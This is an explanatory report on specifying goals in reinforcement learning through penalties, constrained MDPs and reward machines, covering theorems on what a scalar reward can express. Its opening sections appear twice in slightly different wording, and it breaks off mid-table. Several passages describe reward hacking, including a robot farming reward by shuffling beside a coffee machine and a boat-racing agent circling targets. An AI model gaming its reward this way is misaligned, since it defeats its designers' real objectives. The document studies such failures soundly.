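# Constraints and Reward Machines in Reinforcement Learning: Specifying Temporal and Safety Goals Beyond a Single Scalar Reward

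## Why can one reward number be a poor way to state a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The designer therefore has to express everything they want as one number per step.

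The goal of chess is easy to state as a single reward number, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Many researchers take as a working assumption, called the "reward hypothesis", that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number. Some goals provably do not fit this form. Even tasks that look as if they should fit can cause trouble in practice, and these tend to involve a limit or an order in which things must happen.

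### The standard model

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states, and each state describes the current situation, such as the square on which a robot stands. A is the set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

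The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₖ γᵏrₖ

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Discounting keeps the return finite when an episode can go on forever, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

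The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is mainly a requirement on the designer, who has to include in the state everything about the past that still matters.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why the assumption matters. It keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a better estimate:

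q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table's entries converge to the true values, and the action with the largest entry in a state's row is then optimal. But the table has one row per state, so two situations with the same state use the same row, even if very different events led to them.

### The price of a broken decoration

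This report uses an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues throughout. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office building. One square has coffee, another is the office, and some hold decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them. The robot should bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations.

As an invented example, suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and subtracts 0.1 for a broken decoration. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the first move is step 1, so a reward on step k is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. A short route takes 6 steps and breaks a decoration on step 3. A safe route goes around the decoration and takes 10 steps.

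- Short route: 0.9⁶ − 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.53 − 0.07 = 0.46
- Safe route: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the robot breaks the decoration. Nothing went wrong in the learning; a perfect run of Q-learning ends in exactly this policy.

The obvious repair is a larger penalty. The safe route wins once the penalty exceeds (0.9⁶ − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.9³, which is about 0.25. Unfortunately that figure belongs to this floor plan and this discount factor. If the short route stays the same and other things change, the break-even penalty moves a good deal:

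| Length of safe route | Discount factor | Penalty above which the robot takes the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 14 steps | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.04 |

People value the decorations equally in all of these rows, but a robot whose penalty was tuned to 0.3 in one building would break things in the next.

A very large penalty does not settle the matter either, because its effect on the expected return depends on the probability of incurring it. With a penalty of 1, the robot avoids the short route in every row of the table if that route is certain to break the decoration. But if the chance of breakage is only one in five, the short route's expected return is 0.53 − 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.39, still above the safe route's 0.35, so the robot takes the short route.

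In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) object to the use of penalty coefficients across deep learning. A coefficient sets how heavily the requirement is weighted against the objective, but it doesn't set the resulting level of compliance. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level usually takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. The search for a coefficient took seven runs, while a method that worked with the limit directly took one. They also raise a concern about accountability, which seems to me more serious for safety. Lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change to the task.

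## Why can one reward number be a poor way to state a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The designer therefore has to express everything they want as one number per step.

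The goal of chess is easy to state as a reward, since a win can earn a reward of 1 and a loss −1. Many researchers adopt the "reward hypothesis" as a working assumption, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Some goals provably do not fit this form. Even tasks that look as if they should fit can be hard to state in practice, and these difficulties tend to arise when a task involves a limit or an order in which things must happen.

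### The standard model

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩ in *Reward Machines*. S is the set of states, where a state describes the current situation, such as the square a robot stands on. A is the set of actions. p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

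The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₖ γᵏrₖ

An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. Discounting keeps this sum finite when an episode can go on for ever, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

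The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward can depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. In practice, the designer has to include in the state everything about the past that still matters.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why the assumption matters. It keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a better estimate:

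q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the entries converge to the true values, and picking the action with the largest entry is then optimal. But the table has only one row per state, so two situations with the same state use the same row, even if very different events led to them.

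### The price of a broken decoration

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their work with an office robot that moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. One square has coffee, another is the office, and some hold decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them. The robot should bring coffee to the office without breaking anything.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and subtracts 0.1 for a broken decoration. (These amounts and the route lengths below are only illustrative.) With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward on step k is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ, where the first move is step 1. A short route takes 6 steps and crosses a decoration on step 3. A safe route goes around the decoration and takes 10 steps.

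- Short route: 0.9⁶ − 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.531 − 0.073 ≈ 0.46
- Safe route: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the robot breaks the decoration. Nothing went wrong in the learning; a perfect run of Q-learning ends in exactly this policy.

The obvious repair is a larger penalty. The safe route wins once the penalty exceeds (0.9⁶ − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.9³, which is about 0.25. Unfortunately that figure belongs to this floor plan and this discount factor. With the same short route and a different detour or discount, the break-even point moves a good deal:

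| Length of safe route | Discount factor | Penalty above which the safe route wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 14 steps | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.04 |

People value the decorations equally in every row, but a designer who chose 0.3 in the second building and kept it for the third would find the robot breaking things there.

A very large penalty does not guarantee that the robot avoids the risk either, because the expected return includes the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. With a penalty of 1, the robot avoids a route that is certain to break the decoration in every row of the table. But if the short route has only a one-in-five chance of breaking it, the expected return is 0.531 − 0.2 × 0.729 ≈ 0.39. This is higher than the 0.35 for the 10-step detour, so the robot takes the short route.

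Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets how much weight the requirement gets relative to the objective, but it doesn't directly set the level of compliance. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level usually takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven runs, while a method that uses the limit directly can do it in one. They also argue that penalties reduce accountability, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a stated limit visibly changes the task.

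Their argument covers only requirements that are not negotiable. If the office manager thinks a decoration is worth a tenth of a delivery, then a penalty of 0.1 is correct, and the robot that breaks one has done the right thing. The penalty is a poor way to state the requirement when the manager meant "don't break them" and had to make up a number.

Even competent researchers can easily choose badly wrong values for the terms in a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) took reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and compared the returns they gave to two outcomes. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it stays parked. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. All nine would give driving a higher return than staying parked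 even for a policy that crashed more often per kilometre than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. The survey also dates from 2021, so it doesn't show what car makers do now.

If the penalty for crashing is too large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that not moving earns more reward, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject permanently lowering the penalty as the solution. The penalty that discourages crashing without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so it would have to rise as the agent improves, even though the task stays the same. They would base the true penalty on the risk people will tolerate on real roads, and start training with a smaller one as a temporary aid. In practice, all eight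 teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had adjusted the rewards by hand until the agent behaved acceptably.

### A payment that depends on the past

The arithmetic above assumes that the reward can depend on whether the robot has delivered coffee. If the state is just the robot's square, it can't, because r(s, a, s′) has to return the same number for the last step into the office whether or not the robot has been to the coffee machine. If that number is 1, the best policy may well be to walk straight to the office without coffee.

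What the designer needs here is a non-Markovian reward, which *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines as a function from histories of states to rewards. The tempting shortcut is to keep the old kind of reward and pay for the coffee as well. Say the robot gets 0.2 whenever it steps onto the coffee square, which is two steps from the start, and the episode ends when it reaches the office. Now it can step off the coffee square and back on, for ever, and collect 0.2 on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on:

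0.2 × 0.9² / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.85

Picking up the coffee once and taking the short route to the office earns 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.69, even with no penalty for the decoration. So the robot moves back and forth beside the coffee machine and never delivers coffee to the office.

This is reward hacking, also known as specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The agent trains on a proxy reward, here the reward for stepping on certain squares. The true objective is what the designer wants, here coffee in the office and the decorations intact. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A well-known real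 counterpart to the coffee shuffle is a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

### Memory in the reward, limits outside it

The shuffling robot and the decoration-breaking robot suffer from different faults, and researchers have developed a different remedy for each.

Letting the reward depend on history fixes the missing memory. This is always possible in principle within an MDP because, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes, the state can be enlarged to contain the whole past. In practice, the past gets longer with every step, so a Q-learning agent with a table row for each possible past would hardly ever visit the same row twice. The coffee errand needs only one extra bit, "has coffee" or "has no coffee", to tell a delivery from an empty-handed visit.

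A reward machine is a systematic way to add such bits. It is a small finite-state machine that tracks events such as "coffee picked up" and uses them to set the reward for the current step. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it keeps just enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into an ordinary Markovian one, so standard algorithms work again. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", is another way to specify requirements on a sequence of events.

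For the invented price, the remedy is to stop asking the designer for one. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a reward and, beside it, one or more separate cost signals, each with a limit. In the standard form, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as its starting point, the policy should

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

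where cₜ is the cost on step t and d is the limit. For the office robot, cₜ would be 1 on a step that breaks a decoration and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses d, and the limit applies to the average over many episodes.

The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing constrained reinforcement learning, explains how it differs from the ordinary kind using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine during training until the car meets that rate. The algorithm can therefore find a different fine for each floor plan while the designer's limit stays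 the same.

Reward machines and CMDPs both replace a crude reward with something more structured, but they do so differently. A simple reward machine still emits one number per step, and the agent still maximises the sum of those numbers. A CMDP keeps its costs separate from the reward that defines the task.

The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues give for the office task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and ends the episode with no reward if the robot breaks a decoration. On the original floor plan, the short route has a return of 0 and the safe one 0.35, so the robot takes the safe route. But suppose again that the short route only risks breaking the decoration, with probability q. Its expected return is then (1 − q) × 0.531, which is more than 0.35 as long as q is below about 0.34. The robot will therefore accept a one-in-three chance of breaking something to save four steps, even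 though no one decided that this risk was acceptable. A CMDP with d = 0.05 rules out any policy that takes such a route every time, since a breakage with probability one third on step 3 contributes about 0.24 to the expected cost.

A CMDP can keep breakages within the limit, but if its reward and cost depend only on the robot's square, it can still reward the robot for arriving at the office without coffee. The office task needs both a reward that depends on whether the robot has already picked up coffee and a separate limit on broken decorations.

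## Which goals can no single reward function express?

The office robot's plain rewards failed, but a cleverer reward might have worked. Settling that requires a proof about an exact claim. The claim here is the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton stated in 2004: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

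### The five conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, without confirming or refuting it. The paper defines a history as a finite sequence of steps, each with an observation and an action. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, because an agent in an uncertain world can rarely guarantee one particular history.

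Write A ≿ B if the designer likes distribution A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if the designer is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C means A with probability p and C otherwise. The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues add the fifth:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Indifference is fine, but "these can't be compared" is not.
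- **Transitivity.** If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Independence.** A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
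- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. (The discount γ(t) may differ from step to step here, which is more generous than the usual fixed γ.) The first four are enough to give every history h a utility u(h), and hence a reward of a kind: pay the agent u(h·t) − u(h) for taking step t after history h. These payments add up to the right total, but each one depends on the whole past. With the fifth condition, a reward r(t) for the latest step is enough, because

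u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The coffee errand fails this condition if observations show only the robot's square. A step into the office is worth no more than a step down the corridor unless the robot has first visited the coffee machine, in which case the step into the office completes a delivery and is worth one more. The condition would require γ(t) times zero to equal one, which is impossible. The first four conditions still hold, so a reward that depends on whether the robot has already visited the coffee machine solves the problem.

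### What a safety limit breaks

Limits on harm conflict with different axioms. Suppose the office manager tolerates a broken decoration in at most one run in ten, and otherwise wants the highest return. The safe 10-step route has a return of 0.35 and breaks nothing. The short route has a return of 0.53, with no penalty subtracted, but always breaks a decoration. The manager therefore prefers the safe route.

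Now suppose the robot takes the safe route in nine runs out of ten. If it also takes the safe route in the tenth, the average return stays at 0.35. If it takes the short route instead, the average rises to 0.37 and breakages remain within the limit, so the manager prefers the short route. This reversal violates independence, because the other nine runs are the same under both options.

The manager's preferences also violate continuity if the robot can take a slow 14-step route that breaks nothing and has a return of 0.23. The manager ranks the 10-step route first, the slow route second and the short route last, so continuity requires some mixture of the 10-step and short routes to be exactly as good as the slow route. If the robot takes the short route in at most 10% of runs, the mixture returns at least 0.35 and the manager prefers it to the slow route. Above 10%, the manager prefers the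 slow route, so no mixture is exactly as good. Bowling and colleagues use a small environment with four possible histories to show that constrained MDPs can violate both axioms.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could answer that the manager is incoherent, since a broken decoration does the same harm however careful the robot was in its other runs. This reply is fair if the limit only roughly approximates the harm. It is weaker if a contract or regulation sets the limit, because then staying within the limit is itself the requirement.

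An absolute ban breaks fewer axioms than a budget does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. This preference violates the continuity axiom but not the independence axiom. Two numbers can then represent the agent's preferences in a lexicographic ordering, where the agent first compares the probability of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties.

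A practical benefit of keeping independence is that, under standard discounting assumptions, a finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. The drawback of the lexicographic version is that it allows no trade-offs between goals of different priority. A robot with such a goal would give up any number of deliveries to cut the risk from two in a million to one in a million, and if every trip carried some risk, it would never leave its starting square. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-off may be less common in practice.

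Few designers would knowingly hold preferences that violate transitivity. However, a reward function can also be learned from comparisons pooled from many people, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that these can form a cycle. Suppose the pooled judgments favour response 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. No reward function can fit these judgments, because r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃ and r₃ − r₁ would all have to be positive, yet they always add up to zero. The paper adds that a more detailed representation of the responses doesn't help, because it can expose the cycle instead of removing it.

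### Three ways to define a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the problem from the agent's behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a reward function. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward should make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as they all beat the rest.
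- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave others unranked. The returns must follow her ordering.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She could prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, for example, but also give credit for reaching a subgoal within twenty.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward. In a household version of their main example, a cleaning robot alternates forever between two rooms, which are the only two states. In each room, it either dusts (D) or vacuums (V). Alice wants it to dust one room and vacuum the other, and she doesn't mind which.

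The robot has four deterministic policies: DV, VD, DD and VV, where the first letter is its action in room 1. If it starts in room 1 and earns r₁ or r₂ depending on the room, the policy that does X in room 1 and Y in room 2 has the return

G(XY) = [r₁(X) + γ r₂(Y)] / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

G(DV) + G(VD) = G(DD) + G(VV)

since both sides contain the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies each beat the two unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. No choice of rewards can achieve that, at any discount factor.

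Alice's preference violates the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, which allows an earlier step to shrink the gap between two futures but not to change which one is better. Dusting room 2 is the better option if the robot vacuumed room 1 and the worse one if it dusted room 1. Adding memory again solves the problem, because if the state records what the robot did in the last room, a reward function can favor doing something different in the next. For a similar reason, no reward function can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid unless the state records the first move.

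Another of the 2021 counterexamples is less convincing. It requires a reward that distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, which seems right because the two policies produce identical behaviour.

Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task of the three forms, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it in a single action, then solves a linear program to find a reward under which the acceptable policies earn more. To see how often no such reward exists, they ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets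 had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that failures are not limited to contrived cases, but because the sets were random, it provides little evidence about the goals people actually have.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. The office manager had a milder version of this problem when a penalty that worked for one floor plan failed on the next.

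### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study classes of goals that people use in practice. The first is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent has several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ and a rule that ranks all policies by their values J₁, …, Jₖ, where Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π under Rᵢ.

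Theorem 1 of the paper is that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* uses the occupancy measure m, the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × m(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in m. If one reward reproduces the ranking, any two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ must also have the same return under that reward. That return must then be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, up to a constant, because this holds for any linear function that stays fixed whenever k other linear functions do.

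Corollary 5 applies this to a safety limit. The rule is to maximise J₂ among policies with J₁ ≥ c, and to rank policies that miss the threshold by J₁ alone. For the office robot, J₁ could be minus the expected number of breakages and J₂ the return from deliveries. A weighted sum trades one for the other at the same rate everywhere, whereas the threshold makes deliveries irrelevant below c and extra safety irrelevant above it. One reward therefore can't reproduce the ranking, with three exceptions:

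- R₁ and R₂ already rank all policies the same way, so either will do.
- Every policy meets the threshold, so R₂ is enough.
- No policy can exceed the threshold, in which case Skalse and Abate use R₁.

The last exception holds only when no policy can reach the threshold. The paper's wording also includes a threshold equal to the best achievable value, such as a limit of zero breakages. In that case, a reward that ranks the unsafe policies correctly must equal R₁ up to scale, and R₁ gives every perfectly safe policy the same score, whether or not it delivers any coffee. So a single reward generally cannot express a zero limit either.

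*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a compatible view by considering the needs of living things. It accepts that having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine hunger, thirst and the rest into one number. Its objection is based on lethal limits, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" faces a constrained MDP, where the independence axiom fails.

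The second class is risk-averse goals. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function f to the payoff, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate ask whether, given a reward with return G₁, a designer can find another Markov reward with return G₂ = f(G₁). Their Theorem 2 shows that if γ is at least 0.5 and both rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. So f can only rescale and shift the return, which rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

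A cautious agent has to remember how much it has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent randomly receives 0 or 1, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it cares enough about reducing variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal behaviour if the state omits the first number, but adding that number to the state solves the problem.

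Theorem 2 covers many trajectories that could never occur in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, where each state has only one possible past, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would fail in a different environment.

Their third class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "You should always be able to return to the start." The office robot never has to go back to its starting square, but it must not pass through a door that locks behind it. An ordinary reward can penalise that door once the designer has found it. Theorem 3 shows that in any one environment, every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward, but no single ordinary reward works in all environments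 unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing what happens along a single run, can't express these tasks either.

### Does the whole ranking matter?

A strong objection to much of this is that designers usually want good behaviour from the trained agent and don't need a ranking of every policy it might have learned. If the task is a desired policy π, and π is deterministic and depends only on the current state, then a suitable Markov reward always exists. One such reward gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action π prescribes and 0 otherwise. A policy that follows π collects the largest possible return, and any policy that departs from π in a state it visits collects less. Skalse and Abate concede the point and call the question "rather trivial" under this definition. The objection also applies to safety, since a large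 enough penalty makes the robot take the safe route on a known floor plan.

They still require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The reward also has to guide the learner among the mediocre policies it produces. Most of the published driving rewards in the previous section ranked a crash above staying parked, which would be a serious fault even if careful driving scored highest.

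This is a good argument for caring about more than the optimum, but it doesn't show that the reward must rank every policy correctly. Training compares only some policies, and misordering two that it never reaches does no harm. Under the theorems, a reward that misorders one pair of policies fails just as completely as one that misorders half of all pairs. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by using the best single-reward approximation, which is probably what a practitioner most wants to know.

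The reply assumes that the designer knows which actions to reward, and a designer who knew that would hardly need reinforcement learning. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly concede that simple scalar rewards may suffice for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the designer knows about the environment when writing the reward.

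Some negative results, like the one for the cleaning robot's task, only require dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable, not ranking them all. Skalse and Abate also report a result by Shuwa Miura, who defines tasks in the same way and counts a policy as acceptable in a constrained MDP if it meets the limits. Under that definition, constrained MDPs can express every task that Markov rewards can, and some that Markov rewards can't.

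### Goals that need a changing reward

A single reward function may be unable to specify even the best behaviour alone if that behaviour involves randomness. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals of the form "minimise f(d)", where d is the occupancy measure and f is a convex (roughly bowl-shaped) function. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which f is linear, and constrained MDPs are another case.

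Suppose a security robot keeps returning to a junction and should divide its patrols evenly between two identical corridors. A deterministic policy that depends only on the robot's current location always sends it down the same corridor, so it can't meet the goal. Every reward function, however, has at least one such policy that is optimal. For example, rewarding both corridors equally makes the even split optimal, but it also makes "always go left" optimal. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies.

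Their title is nevertheless justified, because standard reinforcement learning can still learn a goal that no single reward expresses if the reward changes during training. In each round, one algorithm sets the rewards and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy that maximises them. If the robot has gone left too often, the next rewards favour going right. The average of the policies approaches a solution, and with suitable algorithms the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K. The method also covers constrained MDPs, where even the best fixed penalty may not be enough.

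### Comparing seventeen formalisms

A designer who finds a single reward too limited might look for a formalism that can express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 candidates. For all 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether the first formalism is at least as expressive as the second, meaning that in every environment the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

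Reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, but both produce only continuous evaluations, in which a tiny change in the policy causes only a tiny change in its score. Under LTL, a tiny change in the policy can cause a large change in the score. For example, a robot that makes deliveries forever under the rule "never break a decoration" satisfies the rule with probability 1 if its trips carry no risk. If each trip carries even a one-in-a-billion independent risk, the robot will eventually break something, and the probability falls to 0. A reward machine that discounts a penalty for the breakage would score these two policies almost the same. LTL suits a strict ban, but it doesn't reward a robot for being nearly perfect.

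LTL has a different limitation, because a formula is either true or false of a given run. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one run from a given start, so a formula can give it only one of two scores. An LTL formula therefore can't rank three such policies as best, middle and worst. A Markov reward can rank all three in some environments.

More general formalisms also have gaps. A designer might want an outcome to have a probability of at least one half and be indifferent to any further increase. No score for individual trajectories can capture this preference, because the average score keeps rising with the probability. Applying a threshold to the average does capture it. Some lexicographic rankings cannot be represented even by assigning a single real number to each policy.

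Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They prove the comparisons of expressivity, but the claim about optimisation is a judgment, and they leave the trade-off between the two for future work. Expressivity has never been the main attraction of Markov rewards. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that these rewards became standard largely because dynamic programming, which builds up long-term values from one-step calculations, works so well with them.

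The comparison also covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current environment state alone. This is a significant restriction for reward machines because an agent trained with one usually observes the machine's state too, so it can remember whether it has picked up the coffee.

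## How does a reward machine work?

A reward machine divides a task into stages, such as before and after the robot picks up the coffee. The same action can earn a different reward in each stage. Events in the environment move the machine between stages. A separate program, the labelling function, has to detect those events.

### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines in 2018, begin with a set P of propositions, each representing an event relevant to the task. For the office robot, P could contain "coffee", "office" and "decoration". The labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes one step of the robot and returns the set of propositions that are true of that step. Most steps return the empty set, because most squares are plain floor.

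A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with five parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states, one for each stage of the task.
- u₀ is the initial machine state.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state, given the current one and the set σ of events on this step.
- δᵣ(u) is the reward function that applies while the machine is in state u.

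In a general reward machine, the output δᵣ(u) is a function r(s, a, s′) that computes the agent's reward for the step. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number that depends on the machine state and the events. A simple machine is enough for the office task. A walking robot that receives a small penalty for the force in its joints needs the general kind, because the penalty varies continuously and a short list of events can't represent it.

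### The machine for the office task

The office machine has two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee", and one terminal state.

| Machine state | Events on this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
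| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot reaches the coffee on step 2 and takes the safe 10-step route:

| Step | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
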